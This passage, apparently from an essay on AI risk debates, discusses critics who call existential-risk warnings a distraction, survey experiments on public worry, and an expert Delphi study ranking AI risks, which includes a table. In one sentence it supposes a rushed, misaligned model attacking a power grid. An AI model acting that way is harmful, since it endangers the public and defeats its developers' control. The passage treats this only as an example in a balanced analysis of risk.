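It also doesn't answer Natasha Lennard, whose argument doesn't depend on what executives believe. Her essay in The Intercept, *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (Lennard, 2026), calls talk of existential risk a convenient way to avoid dealing with harms that AI already causes. She points out that the September warnings came just as opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing. She concedes that AI stocks had fallen during the latest round of warnings, which counts against the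 view that the warnings were meant to raise them. *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (O'Sullivan, 2025) makes a related complaint about technology leaders who present superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can make it safe.

The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether the warnings distract the public from AI's immediate harms. In three online survey experiments, published in PNAS in 2025, 10,800 participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits, and then said how worried they were about various dangers. The headlines about catastrophic risk made people more worried about catastrophe but did not make them less worried about immediate harms such as bias. Participants were much more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe, whichever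 headlines they had read.

The experiments are good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry, so that fear of extinction displaces their other concerns. But they measured opinions just after people had read headlines. Legislatures have limited time for debate and newspapers have limited space, so extinction could still crowd out discussion of data centres in both. Testing that would require comparing what legislators and editors did before and after a wave of warnings. Some measures also avoid the competition for attention. For example, an independent audit can look for discrimination and signs of misalignment at the same time.

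### How experts rank the dangers

In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks from AI over the next five years (*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds, read one another's reasons and can change their answers. The experts rated each risk's severity from 1 to 5 and estimated the chance of a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. They did this first assuming that governments and companies took no further measures against the risks, and then assuming that they took practical, cost-effective ones.

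| Risk | Average severity without new measures | Chance of catastrophe without new measures | Chance with practical measures |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI misalignment | 3.44 or less | about 17% | 9% |

Competitive dynamics tied for the highest severity rating, while misalignment was not in the top five. Yet the experts gave the two almost the same chance of causing a catastrophe. They expected practical measures to reduce the danger from competition slightly more, but the difference is too small to be a strong reason to begin there. The 95% confidence interval for competitive dynamics alone runs from 12.0% to 21.6%, and the experts rated only the risks they knew well, so different people rated different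 risks.

The categories also overlap. "Competitive dynamics" covers races in which developers or states release unsafe systems, and "dangerous capabilities" includes harm from misaligned systems, criminals and accidents. If a company rushed out a misaligned model that attacked a power grid, the disaster could belong in three or four rows of the table. The study therefore can't show how much of the danger comes from markets and how much from the systems themselves. Its threshold for a catastrophe is also far below permanent loss of human control, the outcome that most worries supporters of the superintelligence account.

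The experts were clearer about who should act, giving most of the responsibility to governments, regulators and the developers of general-purpose AI. They judged users and the public to be the most vulnerable. Saeri and colleagues see a familiar problem in this, because a developer that slows down bears the whole competitive disadvantage while the benefits go mostly to other people. When all the experts could name three top concerns from the full list, the most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, was named by only 26.8% of them.
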